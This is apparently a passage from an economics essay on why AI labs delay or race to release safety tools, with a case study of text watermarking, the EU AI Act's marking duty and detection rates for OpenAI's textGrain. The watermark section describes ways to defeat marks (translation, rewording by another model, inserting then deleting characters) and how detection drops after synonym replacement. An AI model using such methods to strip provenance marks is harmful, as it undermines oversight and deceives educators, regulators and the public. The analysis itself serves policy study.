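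Li applies this last result to a real event. Thailand, Laos and Myanmar had long failed to control drug trafficking on their shared border. In October 2011, attackers killed the crews of two Chinese cargo ships on the Mekong river, and within months China took the lead in setting up joint patrols. Li suggests that the attack raised the value China could place on security in the region above anyone else's. This is only one case that fits the theory, and a powerful government might have reacted the same way without any waiting game. Still, a scandal at one AI company might end a long wait for a safety tool in a similar way.

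### What a deadline does

*Volunteering and the Strategic Value of Ignorance* (Morath, 2011) adds a deadline at which someone picks one of two players at random to do the job if neither has volunteered. A team leader might do this at the end of a meeting. The deadline gives the players another reason to wait, because each has a 50% chance of avoiding the job in a random draw.

Suppose the tool is worth 20 to each of two labs, release costs 5, and each year of waiting costs each lab 2. Waiting for the draw reduces a lab's expected release cost from 5 to 2.5. This saving equals the cost of waiting 1.25 years, so neither lab releases during the last 1.25 years before the deadline. If the deadline is further away than that, each lab may release before this final period, and its expected gain is 15, the same as without a deadline. If neither has released by the start of the final period, both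 wait until the deadline.

A shorter deadline works better, even though neither lab releases before it. With six months to go, both labs wait for the draw, and each expects 20 − 2.5 − 1, or 16.5. An immediate draw would avoid the delay and give each lab 17.5. A distant deadline may therefore be useless to the labs, while a very near one removes most of the loss. It requires an authority that can order the chosen lab to release and that no one has reason to think will back down.

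A deadline can also make it useful for a lab not to know its own cost of release. Suppose a lab's cost is equally likely to be 2 or 8, the lab can find out which for free, and the draw is a year away. A lab that hasn't checked acts as if its cost were 5, so it waits for the draw. If its rival has checked and found a cost of 2, the rival does best by releasing at once. In Morath's model, the lab gains this advantage only if the rival can see that it hasn't checked. A lab always does better to find out its cost when the deadline is distant, but when the deadline is near, it might put off reviewing what it would take to publish its code and make sure its rivals knew.

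### Tools that need constant upkeep

In the games described so far, one release ends the game. But someone has to keep improving a database of attacks, or a classifier that must keep up with new tricks. *Game of Variable Contributions to the Common Good under Uncertainty* (Kwon, 2019) models two players who share a stock of something useful that tends to decline over time, with random ups and downs. Either player can add any amount at any moment, at a fixed cost per unit. One of the paper's examples is orange juice advertising, which helps growers who didn't pay for it.

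A single owner would choose a minimum level and top up the stock whenever it fell below that. When two similar players share the benefit, there is an equilibrium in which both contribute gradually. Kwon regards this equilibrium as the natural counterpart of the random delays in the ordinary waiting game. The stock is lower because each player holds back, hoping the other will add to it.

Kwon finds that when the players differ, the gradual equilibrium no longer holds, and at least one player goes back to prompt, lump-sum top-ups. One lab with much more at stake than the others might therefore maintain a shared safety tool better than several equal partners would. However, Kwon's model has only two players, and both always see the condition of the stock.

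### What people do in experiments

Economists have tested these predictions in laboratory experiments. Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman (2001), in *Volunteering a Public Service*, used groups whose members differed, so that the backward reasoning described above picked out one person who should volunteer at once. The participants didn't treat this as the obvious way to play. In groups of three, the predicted volunteer stepped forward only 41% of the time, not much more often than if the groups had drawn lots. Bilodeau and colleagues found that a simpler explanation generally fit the results well, in which people couldn't predict what the others would do and tried to maximise their expected payoff given that uncertainty.

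Otsubo and Rapoport (2008), in *Dynamic Volunteer's Dilemmas over a Finite Horizon*, gave all players the same payoffs, which shrank over time. The groups largely failed to settle on one immediate volunteer. On average, though, players volunteered earlier than the symmetric equilibrium predicts, and more readily when the cost of volunteering was low. They also varied considerably in their willingness to free-ride.

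Lin (2013), in *Other-regarding Preferences in Experimental Dynamic Volunteer's Dilemmas*, used a similar game with 112 students in Taiwan. In each round, two players separately chose when to stop a 30-step countdown, or never to stop it. Whoever chose the earlier time became the volunteer. If someone volunteered at the start, the other player earned 20.95, while the volunteer earned 3.00 in the high-cost version and 6.99 in the low-cost version. If neither player ever volunteered, both earned 1. Each student played 30 rounds against other students, then 30 against a computer, then 30 against students again. The predictions in the table come from applying Lin's formulas to players who care only about their own earnings.

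| | Predicted | Against students | Against a computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| High cost: volunteered at once | 1% | 5% | 19% |
| High cost: never volunteered | 65% | 51% | 38% |
| Low cost: volunteered at once | 4% | 9% | 15% |
| Low cost: never volunteered | 21% | 29% | 19% |

Far fewer students refused to volunteer when the cost was low, as the theory predicts. But in both versions more students volunteered immediately than predicted, and in the low-cost version more also refused altogether than predicted.

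Students were more willing to volunteer against the computer than against each other, even though the computer copied choices that students had made in earlier rounds and so was no more likely to volunteer than a human opponent. Lin concludes that they held back against each other out of envy, because they disliked paying a cost that left another person better off than themselves. The stakes were small, with average earnings of about US$16 to US$25, and companies may behave differently from students. But unlike the students, companies that compete for customers have a commercial reason to mind a rival's gain.

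In most of these experiments, each round is a separate game between strangers, but AI labs face the same rivals repeatedly. *The infinitely repeated volunteer's dilemma* reports experiments in which pairs of players who met repeatedly usually took turns volunteering when their costs were equal. When their costs differed, the player with the lower cost was more likely to volunteer. Labs could also take turns, with one releasing an auditing tool this year and another releasing a classifier the next. Taking turns would be harder for labs than for the players, because the tools differ in cost and value, and a lab can't easily tell whether a rival that has released nothing is skipping its turn or has nothing ready.

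## How competition changes the release date

In the basic waiting game, the labs don't compete for customers. Suppose instead that Lab A has a classifier that blocks dangerous requests better than anything Lab B has, and that some banks buy from A for that reason. If A publishes the classifier, B can install it and win some of those banks. The profit that moves from A to B is the competitive advantage, *b*. Release may also bring A a reward that only the first lab to release receives, such as a reputation for safety or influence over an industry standard. This reward is *a*. No published model seems to cover exactly this game, so the formula below extends the basic one.

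### When release helps a rival

A lab that releases now gets *V* − *c* − *b* + *a*. A lab whose rival releases first gets *V* + *b*, because it receives the tool for free and wins some of the rival's customers. The gap between the two is

(*V* + *b*) − (*V* − *c* − *b* + *a*) = *c* + 2*b* − *a*.

As in the basic game, a lab is indifferent between releasing and waiting when the expected gain from its rival's going first equals the interest it loses by waiting:

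λ(*c* + 2*b* − *a*) = *r*(*V* − *c* − *b* + *a*), so λ = *r*(*V* − *c* − *b* + *a*) / (*c* + 2*b* − *a*).

The advantage *b* counts twice in the denominator because the releaser loses it and the rival gains it. If *b* is 5 and A releases, A loses 5. If B releases first, A avoids that loss and also gains 5 from B, so A is 10 better off than if it had released. If the lost profit instead went to customers through lower prices, the rival would gain nothing from a release, *b* would count only once, and the labs would wait less.

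In the running example, *V* is 20, *c* is 5 and *r* is 0.1. If *b* is 5 and there is no reward, each lab's release rate is 0.1 × 10 / 15, or about 0.067 a year. The average wait for the first release rises from 1.67 years to 7.5 years.

| *b* | *a* | Release rate of each lab | Average wait (years) | Share of the tool's value lost to delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.67 | 14% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.14 | 3.5 | 26% |
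| 5 | 0 | 0.067 | 7.5 | 43% |
| 10 | 0 | 0.02 | 25 | 71% |
| 15 or more | 0 | 0 | No release | 100% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.15 | 3.3 | 25% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 11% |
| 5 | 14 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 2% |

In practice, a wait of 25 years means the labs probably never release the tool, since almost any AI tool would be obsolete by then.

Once *b* reaches 15, a lab that released the tool would have nothing left after paying 5 for the release and losing 15 to its rival. Neither lab releases it, although the tool is still worth 35 to the two together, because the profit one lab loses goes to the other. A company that owned both labs would release the tool immediately.

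### Rewards for the first lab

A reward shortens the wait by making release more attractive and narrowing the gap between releasing and free-riding. With the competitive loss *b* at 5, a reward *a* of 10 cuts the average wait from 7.5 years to 1.25. But a reward that only matches the lost profit doesn't undo the effect of competition. When *a* and *b* are both 5, the labs wait 3.3 years, and *a* has to rise to 8.75 to bring the wait back to 1.67 years. A modest reward achieves little when the competitive loss is large. With *b* at 15, a reward of 5 gets the labs to release eventually, but after 30 years on average.

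A payment from the rival would be more effective than an equal reward from anyone else. If B had to pay A a fee of 5 to use the tool, A would gain 5 by releasing first and B would gain 5 less by waiting. The fee would exactly cancel a competitive loss of 5.

Acemoglu, Bimpikis and Ozdaglar similarly found that firms that can learn from one another's experiments experiment too little without intervention. Well-designed patents can bring about the best outcome for society, while subsidies typically can't. But a patent licence fee would exclude any lab that refused to pay it, and that lab's customers would go without the protection.

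### When waiting turns into a race

With *b* at 5, the gap *c* + 2*b* − *a* reaches zero when *a* is 15. When *a* is higher, a lab does better by releasing the tool than by letting its rival do so, so each lab tries to preempt the other instead of waiting. If the tool is finished, both labs try to publish immediately and users get it without delay, but preemption causes trouble if the tool still needs work.

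The standard account comes from Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, where two firms decide when to adopt a new technology. Hoppe (2002) explains the reasoning in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*. Adoption gets cheaper over time, so a firm that is sure of going first has a best date to adopt. But if one firm plans to adopt on that date, the other can take the lead by adopting slightly earlier. The first firm can foresee this and move earlier still. The date keeps getting earlier until going first is no better than going second.

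Suppose, for example, that a safety tool works but is still rough, and that *a* is 20 and *b* is 5. The cost of releasing the tool, including repairing faults after publication, falls steadily from 25 today to 5 in two years.

1. A lab that was sure of going first would wait the full two years. It would then gain 30, while its rival gained 25.
2. The rival would rather have the 30, so it would plan to release just before the two years were up. Each lab then has a reason to move ahead of the other.
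3. The process stops at 18 months. Release costs 10 at that point, and both labs gain 25 whichever of them releases.

The tool comes out six months early, with some faults unfixed. In today's money, the labs gain 21.5 each instead of an average of 22.5. If the reward for being first were 25 instead of 20, the tool would come out after only one year, so the reward can be too large as well as too small.

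Firms may not race even when going first would benefit them. Fudenberg and Tirole found that if the gain from preemption is small enough, both firms may wait and adopt together at a later date that suits them better. They also found that the threat of preemption equalizes payoffs between two firms, but doesn't generally do so among three or more. Hoppe adds that firms tend to adopt later if they are unsure how capable their rival is. AI labs usually know little about their rivals' unreleased tools, so they may race less fiercely than the example suggests.

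Some evidence suggests that competition speeds up adoption. Hoppe describes a study by Genesove of American daily newspapers, which were switching to offset printing presses in the 1960s. Where one of two newspapers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt the new press than it would otherwise have been. But a study of computer-controlled machine tools in Britain found little sign that firms cared about their place in the order of adoption. Both studies concern equipment that a firm buys for its own use, whereas a lab that publishes a safety tool also equips its rivals, so it has less reason to hurry.

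### Tools that might fail

So far, we have assumed that both labs know the tool works. In Hoppe's summary of her model from *Second-mover advantage in the strategic adoption of new technology under uncertainty* (2000), a new technology may turn out to be worthless. The first firm to adopt it finds out whether it works, and its rival learns the result without having to adopt it. If the technology will probably succeed, the firms race to adopt it. Below a certain probability of success, they play a waiting game, in which each would rather let the other take the risk.

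The same switch happens in the running example. Suppose the tool works with probability *p*. If it fails, nobody gains anything, and the lab that released it has still spent *c*. The lab that releases can expect *p*(*V* − *b* + *a*) − *c*, and its rival can expect *p*(*V* + *b*). With *a* at 20 and *b* at 5, releasing is better than waiting if *p* is above one-half and worse if it is below. The average wait is about seven months when *p* is 0.4, 1.8 years when it is 0.3, and 7.5 years when it is 0.2.

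Hoppe points out that a slightly lower chance of success can leave both firms better off. When firms race, they may adopt a technology so early that they waste most of what they could have gained, and a little more doubt can stop the race. The same might be true of a half-finished safety tool, if doubts about its quality persuaded the labs to keep testing.

Racing also affects how much testing a lab does. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) models two players who can each pay for information before deciding whether to take a risky action. More research costs money and gives the rival more time to act first. Players who start out fairly optimistic therefore gather less information and are more likely to take the risk immediately. A lab already confident in its watermark detector might likewise skip the tests that would have shown how often the detector labels real photographs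 as fakes.

Hoppe cites research by Golder and Tellis on 50 markets, which found that almost half of the pioneering companies had failed and that later entrants were more successful on average. Earlier studies had left out the pioneers that failed, which made going first look better than it was. For an AI lab, however, a failed safety tool would rarely threaten the whole company.

It can be hard to tell in advance whether a lab will gain more by releasing a safety tool first or second. *Quick or Persistent?* (2015) points out that this is often unclear in markets generally. Two labs might begin by waiting for each other, then start to race once it becomes clear that the first tool will set the standard.

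### Two AI firms deciding when to deploy

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study whether competition makes firms deploy AI products too early. In their model, the same two firms may either race or wait.

Each firm has a product that may be unsafe, and it can deploy the product in the first of two periods, in the second, or never. A safe product earns a profit in each period. An unsafe one causes a catastrophe as soon as the firm deploys it. The firm then pays only part of the damage and withdraws the product to prevent further harm.

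When a firm deploys in the first period, both it and its rival learn for certain whether its product is safe. A firm that holds back can run a beta test, meaning a trial before the public launch. The test never flags a safe product as unsafe, but it may miss an unsafe one. The firm also learns from its rival's experience, because the two products' risks are correlated. If both firms build on similar models, a fault in one product makes a fault in the other more likely.

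A firm that deploys first with a safe product keeps more than half of the market after its rival arrives, whereas firms that deploy in the same period split the market equally. Choi and colleagues focus on cases where deploying in the first period loses money on average, so a firm does it only to gain information or market share.

Two invented examples show how the model works. A monopoly with a safe product earns 1 per period, a catastrophe costs the firm 1, and both periods count equally. The firms' risks are perfectly correlated, so either both products are safe or neither is.

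In the race example, each product has a 55% chance of being unsafe, the beta test catches every fault, and the first firm keeps 80% of the market. In the waiting example, the chance of being unsafe is 60%, the test catches 75% of unsafe products, and the first firm keeps only 60% of the market. The formulas in the paper give these expected profits:

| | Race example | Waiting example |
|---|---|---|
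| Both firms hold back and test | 0.225 each | 0.069 each |
| One firm deploys early | 0.26 for that firm, 0.09 for its rival | 0.04 for that firm, 0.16 for its rival |
| Both firms deploy early | 0.175 each | 0.10 each |

In the race example, the firms would earn the most in total if both held back, because the test gives them all the information they need. But each firm earns more by deploying early, whatever the other does. So both deploy early and each earns 0.175 instead of 0.225, an outcome Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom.

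In the waiting example, the test misses some faults, so an early deployment gives both firms useful information. If one firm deployed early, they would earn 0.20 together, compared with about 0.14 if both held back. But the firm that deployed would get only 0.04, less than it gets by holding back. Both firms therefore wait, each hoping to learn from the other's deployment.

Some races depend on what each firm expects the other to do. If the risks in the race example are independent instead of correlated, a firm will deploy early only if it thinks its rival will. Choi and colleagues attribute this kind of race to the fear of missing out. Firms that both deploy also share the first-period losses, so each loses less than it would by deploying alone. If the risks are independent and the first firm's market share is 70% instead of 80%, both firms hold back.

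Choi and colleagues then worked out how the result changes across many combinations of values, with liability equal to profit and both periods counting equally:

- As the probability that the products are unsafe rises, the main danger changes from a race to too little early deployment. Above about 73%, neither firm deploys early, and holding back is also best for the two together.
- A larger advantage for the first firm can turn waiting into a race, but only if the probability of being unsafe is below two-thirds.
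- Closer correlation makes a race more likely where races can occur. Where firms tend to wait for each other, it generally makes that more likely too.
- Better beta testing has no simple effect. It can make either problem more or less common.

They judge a race or a delay by the firms' combined profit, which leaves out customers and the victims of accidents. When they include those groups and the potential damage is very large, early deployment is worse for society as well, unless the future counts for much more than the present. Where early deployment is worse for society, a delay that costs the firms money may be good for everyone else.

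### What carries over to safety tools

Free-riding on information carries over most easily to AI labs. If one lab publishes a classifier, its rivals can see how quickly attackers get round it and how many harmless requests it blocks. A lab with a similar classifier can then learn whether its own is likely to fail without releasing it. Labs could therefore wait for each other even if release cost nothing and gave competitors no other advantage. Good private testing would weaken this reason for delay, because a lab that can find its classifier's faults itself has less to learn from a rival's release.

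The first firm's extra market share corresponds roughly to the reward *a*, which a lab gets when, for example, its early watermark becomes the industry standard. A lab may also release a tool because it fears that a rival is about to set that standard. But a lab that gives its tool away has no sales to protect, so the advantage of releasing first is probably smaller than it is for a product.

Other parts of the model fit safety tools less well. In the model, the rival always has its own product and never receives a free copy of the first firm's. With a safety tool, the prospect of a free copy is the main reason to wait. A firm in the model can also withdraw an unsafe product and stop the harm, but a lab can't take back code once others have downloaded it. Finally, the usual danger of a weak safety tool is that people rely on it and take fewer precautions of their own. It seldom causes a catastrophe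 directly.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model of AI competition, in which two firms advance a technology that may end in disaster and each decides when to stop. Their decisions depend on how quickly and reliably each firm learns that the other has stopped. If they learn immediately, they stop within a predictable range. If they learn slowly but reliably enough, each prefers to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. If they learn too slowly, both may continue until disaster strikes.

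Stopping is like releasing a safety tool because both firms benefit when either one does it, though the first to act may fall behind. Rivals can see a published tool immediately, which should help labs that want to respond to a release with one of their own.

### When waiting earns money

In the basic game, labs only lose by waiting, but a lab may profit from a tool while keeping it private. It could sell access or win customers with a product that its rivals can't match. In the running example with *b* and *a* at zero, each lab loses 1.5 for every year it waits. If it also earns 1 a year until someone releases the tool, its net loss is 0.5 a year. The release rate then falls from 0.3 to 0.1, and the average wait rises from 1.67 years to five. If it earns 1.5 a year or more, it has no reason to release the tool.

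*A Reverse War of Attrition* (Stańczak and Struski, 2026) studies what limits how long competitors delay when waiting benefits them. Its main example is two shops that sell the same product and still have stock they bought cheaply. The price of new stock has gone up, so both will have to raise their prices eventually. The shop that does so first loses its customers to the other. The shop that holds out sells more for a while, but its stock runs down faster and it may be left with empty shelves and angry customers.

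In Stańczak and Struski's model, each player earns money while it waits, and a rival's move may increase those earnings. But a player still waiting when its rival moves also suffers a one-off penalty. The stock that makes waiting profitable also limits how long a player can wait. Stańczak and Struski mention reserved computing power for AI as another possible example of such a stock, though they don't apply the model to safety tools.

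Suppose two labs each earn 2 a year by selling access to their own version of a tool, and both versions will be obsolete in five years. If one lab publishes its version for free, the other loses 4 in reputation for having held back. For simplicity, suppose the other lab's sales don't change. The paper's formulas imply that neither lab publishes during the first three years. Each picks a date at random from the last two years, and the first release comes after about three years and eight months on average. If the reputational loss is 8 instead of 4, either lab may publish at any time after the first year, and the average time to the first release falls to two years and four months.

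If a rival's release doubled the other lab's income, as it can for the shops, the labs would wait longer. With a penalty of 4, neither would publish for more than three and a half years. For most tools, a rival's release seems more likely to reduce the other lab's income, because customers have little reason to pay for something they can get free elsewhere. Stańczak and Struski's results don't cover that case. The two researchers also assume that players fix their dates in advance and keep to them even after a rival has moved. That makes sense for a factory that has booked a maintenance crew, but a software company can usually change a release date much more easily.

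### What an outsider could measure

For a finished tool that works, labs wait if *c* + 2*b* is greater than *a* and race if it is smaller. Outsiders can't observe *a*, *b* or *c* directly, but they could look for evidence of each.

| Condition | Possible evidence | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|
| The tool wins customers that rivals could take by copying it | Customers who give the safety feature as a reason for buying; sales after similar releases | Delays it |
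| The first tool is likely to become the standard | How often later tools in the same field adopted the first one's format | Hastens it |
| Release takes a lot of work | Staff time spent on testing and documentation | Delays it |
| The tool may fail in public | Error rates in independent tests | Delays it if failure is likely |
| The lab sells access to the tool | Revenue from paid access | Delays it, unless holding out carries a heavy penalty |

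The evidence about customers matters most because *b* counts twice, but it is also easy to get wrong. A lab that wants to keep a tool private has a reason to exaggerate how much its rivals would gain from it, and a lab that has just released one may play down what it gave away. Past releases are a better guide than the labs' claims if someone has recorded which rivals adopted the tool and whether customers switched labs.

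Competition can bring a release forward only if a lab would otherwise have held the tool back. In the running example, a lab with no rivals would publish as soon as the tool worked, since it would gain 15 and have no rival to wait for, so competition can't make the release any earlier. Competition can help when a lab without rivals would test for longer than users want, or would keep selling access because nobody threatened to publish a free alternative.

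If *b* has the effect that the formula implies, labs should publish auditing software sooner after finishing it than they publish classifiers of similar quality. Customers rarely see a lab's auditing software, so the lab should lose little business by publishing it, whereas a classifier that helps to win contracts is worth more to a competitor. Testing this prediction would require knowing when each tool first worked, which labs seldom disclose.

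## Text watermarking: a finished tool that was not released

OpenAI could reportedly add a hidden watermark to ChatGPT's text by about 2023, but it didn't announce a plan to do so by default anywhere until October 2026. The earlier date is roughly known because reporters saw internal documents.

### How a text watermark works

A chatbot writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, then uses a random number to pick one based on those probabilities. In *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules*, Desmarais gives an example from Xiang Li, who co-wrote the technical report on OpenAI's current watermark. After "today the weather is", the model might choose between "warm" and "cool". A watermark replaces the random number with one calculated from a secret key and the preceding words. The sentence still reads normally,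 but a detector with the same key can recalculate the numbers and test whether the words match them more often than they would by chance.

In one simple version, the key and the previous word determine how the vocabulary is split into a green half and a red half, and the model chooses green words more often. A person writing without the key picks green words about half the time. Suppose 130 of the 200 words in a passage are green. Fewer than 1 in 50,000 unmarked passages would have that many by chance, so the detector reports a watermark. If 26 words out of 40 are green, the proportion is the same, but about 1 in 25 unmarked passages would have at least that many. Short texts are therefore hard to test. Mathematics is also hard to test, because often only one next word is correct and the watermark can't affect which word the model chooses.

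Replacing a word damages the watermark at both that word and the next, because the next word's green list depends on it. If someone replaces a quarter of the 200 words, only about 56% of neighbouring pairs stay intact. The expected number of green words drops to 117, which unwatermarked text would reach by chance in about one passage in 100. If the green list depends on the previous four words instead of one, the expected number drops to 107, which unwatermarked text would reach in about one passage in six.

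Bray (2026) points out in *Text Watermarking* that a company has to keep only the random-number generator's starting value secret, so it can publish its method without letting anyone else detect its marks. A detector for ChatGPT's text therefore can't recognise text from another company's chatbot.

### The cost of marking alone

A lab that watermarks the text its chatbot writes may lose customers who dislike the mark, whereas in the earlier examples a lab lost customers because rivals copied its tool. These customers can move to a chatbot without a watermark, and so can students who want to cheat, which makes marking a weakest-link problem. Willison (2024) concluded that with several good chatbots available, a watermark was ineffective and put the company that added it at a competitive disadvantage.

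Suppose two labs each gain public trust worth 3 if both watermark their chatbots' text. If only one does, each gains trust worth 1, but customers worth 3 move from its chatbot to the other lab's.

| | Lab B marks | Lab B doesn't mark |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A marks | Both gain 3 | A loses 2, B gains 4 |
| Lab A doesn't mark | A gains 4, B loses 2 | Neither gains anything |

Each lab does better by not watermarking, whatever the other does, so neither watermarks. If each lab's payoff when both watermarked were 5, a lab would be willing to watermark as long as it trusted its rival to do the same. The labs would then need only reassurance about each other, whereas with the original payoffs they need an outside authority to require both to watermark.

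### What OpenAI knew

On 4 August 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had debated its text watermarking project internally for roughly two years and that the tool had been ready for about a year, as quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*. One person familiar with the matter said releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has built a text watermarking method to detect ChatGPT-written content* reports that internal documents rated the tool 99.9% effective. That figure means little without the length of the passages, the amount of editing and the rate of false alarms.

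OpenAI had also commissioned a survey in April 2023, in which people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In its survey of ChatGPT users that month, 69% thought such a tool would lead to false accusations of using AI, and just under 30% expected to use ChatGPT less "if it deployed watermarks and a rival didn't", as the Journal put it in a passage Willison quotes.

The survey of ChatGPT users asked about a case where OpenAI watermarked its text and a rival did not. It doesn't show how many users would cut back if every chatbot marked its text, so it can't separate resistance to the watermark itself from the effect of having an alternative. Tom's Hardware left out the condition about a rival and wrote that 30% would likely switch to a competitor if OpenAI deployed the tool, although the survey asked about using ChatGPT less, not leaving it. The other survey polled the wider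 public, who would gain from detection, whereas ChatGPT's users would have the mark in their own work.

OpenAI gave its reasons on the day the story appeared, in an update to an earlier blog post. It described the method as highly accurate, even after local changes such as paraphrasing. But it said that someone determined to cheat could easily defeat the method by translating the text, having another AI model reword it, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character between every pair of words and then deleting the characters.

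OpenAI's other concern was fairness to people who aren't native English speakers. They are more likely to need ChatGPT to correct the English in an essay they have written, and the corrected text may carry a watermark even though the ideas and argument are their own. OpenAI had also withdrawn an earlier detector after seven months because it caught too little AI text and raised false alarms.

The watermark still has some value despite these serious objections. Language Log noted that naive cheaters would still be caught once such methods were widely used. Many students who would paste in a chatbot's answer might not bother to run it through a second program.

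### Was it competition or a weak tool?

OpenAI doesn't seem to have been waiting for a rival to supply the technology. Google announced in May 2024 that SynthID could mark text and published the code that October. In the basic waiting game, that release would have ended the wait. But ChatGPT's text still went without a default watermark for another two years, so the obstacle was using a watermark rather than obtaining one.

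The tool's weakness was real. OpenAI has published test results for its current watermark, textGrain, which may differ from the one it had in 2023. The detection rates below are reported by Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, and by Desmarais. The detector was set to flag about 1% of unmarked passages by mistake. The unedited passages were about psychology, a subject that allows many choices of wording.

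| Passage | Share detected |
|---|---|
| 200 tokens (about 150 words), unedited | about 80% |
| 400 tokens (about 300 words), unedited | about 95% |
| 400 tokens in the editing test, before changes | 92% |
| The same, with 10% of words replaced by synonyms | 66% |
| The same, with up to 25% replaced | 17% |

If 20 of 200 students hand in essays written by ChatGPT and leave the text unchanged, the detector catches about 18 of them and wrongly flags about 2 of the other 180. If the 20 replace a quarter of the words, it catches only 3 or 4 of them and still flags about 2 honest students, so more than a third of the accusations are false.

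But OpenAI decided to use textGrain in Europe despite these results once the law required some form of marking, so weak performance evidently didn't rule out a watermark. The decision doesn't prove that fear of losing customers had held the company back, since the threat of a fine could also have outweighed sincere worries about fairness.

The two explanations reinforce each other. A mark that people can easily remove does the public little good, so even a small loss of customers may stop a lab from using it. The user survey shows that OpenAI had looked into that loss, and the company's account of evasion explains why it might have expected little in return. The published evidence doesn't show which mattered more to the company.

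### The European rules

OpenAI moved sooner on images, and in May 2026 it began combining Google's SynthID with signed file labels that follow C2PA, an open standard that Adobe, the BBC and several camera makers also use. On 31 July OpenAI extended SynthID to audio, according to Mynavi News' *Claude「不可視のウオーターマーク」に利用者反発、解約報告も* (2026). Ordinary text has no file to carry a signed label, and rewording it is far easier than redrawing a picture.

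Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires the companies that supply generative AI systems to mark their output in a form that machines can detect. It covers text, images, audio and video, and it applies to companies outside Europe if their systems' output is intended for use there. The main dates were:

- **June 2026:** The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on how to comply.
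- **2 August 2026:** The duty took effect for new systems.
- **2 December 2026:** The grace period ended for systems already on the market before August.
- **2 February 2027:** Companies that signed the code must have made their watermark detectors work together.

A breach can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* that 82 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, had signed the part of the code for suppliers. Signing doesn't guarantee compliance with the law, but in its briefing *EU AI Act* (2026), the law firm Faegre Drinker expects regulators to look more closely at companies that haven't signed.

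### Anthropic marks first

Anthropic applied its text watermark worldwide, not just in Europe. Claude models launched in the EU from 2 August were to carry it from the start, and Anthropic said it was updating older ones. Some customers objected that the mark would appear in work they had written themselves and had only asked Claude to translate or proofread. One policy worker cancelled a subscription costing at least $100 a month and said he was moving to Cursor and Grok 4.6, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026).

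This was close to the situation in OpenAI's survey, because one company marked its text while a major rival didn't. The visible reaction was small for Anthropic, which had 300,000 business customers in September 2025. Business Insider interviewed four users who said they had cancelled, and dozens more said the same on social media. Shah (2026), in *Claude watermark backlash drives users to cancel subscriptions*, reported that Anthropic had seen no statistically significant rise in cancellations.

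The comparison is inexact because OpenAI asked whether people would use ChatGPT less, which they could do without cancelling. Anthropic made its statement within days of its announcement, and no outsider has checked it. Many customers may not know about the watermark, and Claude's users may differ from ChatGPT's. Even so, nearly 30% looks like a poor forecast of how many customers a company would lose by being the only one to watermark, although OpenAI couldn't have known that in 2023.

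Critics also argued that steering a model's choice of words must make its writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). The code therefore exempts texts under 200 tokens, a threshold the drafters discussed with the major suppliers.

### Where things stood on 2 December

On 5 October, OpenAI published its plan in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, which called text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". Over the following weeks, the company would mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, for users in the EU. It would not mark text elsewhere by default. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models could turn on the watermark for selected models anywhere in the world, but it was off by default. OpenAI also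 said it would open-source the technology.

Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026) reported on 3 December that the grace period had ended. Public reports don't establish whether OpenAI had finished its European rollout by then, or whether Anthropic had updated all its older models. InfoQ reported that Google had put SynthID into the systems that run its Gemini chatbot. Meta and Microsoft had made a commitment by signing the code, but it remains unconfirmed whether their chatbots' text carried marks by the deadline.

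### What the legal duty changed

A duty that covers every supplier makes it harder for customers in Europe to avoid the mark by switching chatbots. In the two-lab example, a lab whose rival marks its text gains 4 by leaving its own text unmarked and 3 by marking it, so an expected fine above 1 makes marking the better choice. If the rival doesn't mark, the expected fine has to exceed 2. A fine between 1 and 2 therefore works only if each lab expects the other to comply. The public list of signatories may strengthen that expectation, especially while enforcement authorities are still building capacity.

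OpenAI turned the watermark on by default only in the EU, where the law applied, and this is the most telling evidence about incentives. The tool had the same faults everywhere, so they don't explain the difference. OpenAI said that a regional start would give it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback", which is reasonable for a new technology, but a company that saw marking as a commercial disadvantage would be expected to do the same. Anthropic faced the same law and marked text everywhere, so the law alone doesn't determine what a company does outside the EU. If Claude loses customers to ChatGPT outside the EU but not inside it, that would be better evidence that marking drives customers away than any survey.

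The duty does less to improve the quality of watermarks. Article 50 requires marking to be effective and robust only "as far as this is technically feasible", and neither the law nor the code sets a minimum detection rate. A company that spends heavily on a more durable mark gets little in return and may annoy customers who worry about their text being marked. Competitive pressure could therefore affect how well companies mark text instead of whether they mark it.

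It is also still unclear how well textGrain works. Rijo reported that it matched or outperformed the alternatives, including SynthID, in OpenAI's own comparisons, but OpenAI's documents gave no figures. When Desmarais spoke to two outside researchers with access to textGrain, neither had begun testing it. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) analyzes the system mathematically. Some older schemes let the watermarking key decide every word, so the same prompt can keep producing the same answer. textGrain leaves part of the choice to chance, which makes the answers more varied but the watermark harder to detect.

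In their model, a text has *n* tokens, of which a fraction *n*^−*p* keep their mark after editing. The uncertainty about each next token is *n*^−*q*. In the basic version of textGrain, no detector works reliably in very long texts if *p* + *q* is above ½. For two older schemes, the limit is 2*p* + *q* = 1. In a text of 10,000 tokens with *q* at 0.2, ignoring constants, textGrain needs about 6% of the tokens to keep their mark, while the older schemes need about 2.5%. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee trace the difference to a detail of textGrain's design and show that a different scheme could preserve as much variety and still be detectable in some cases where textGrain isn't. They also propose a better detector, so part of the weakness might be fixable without changing the mark.

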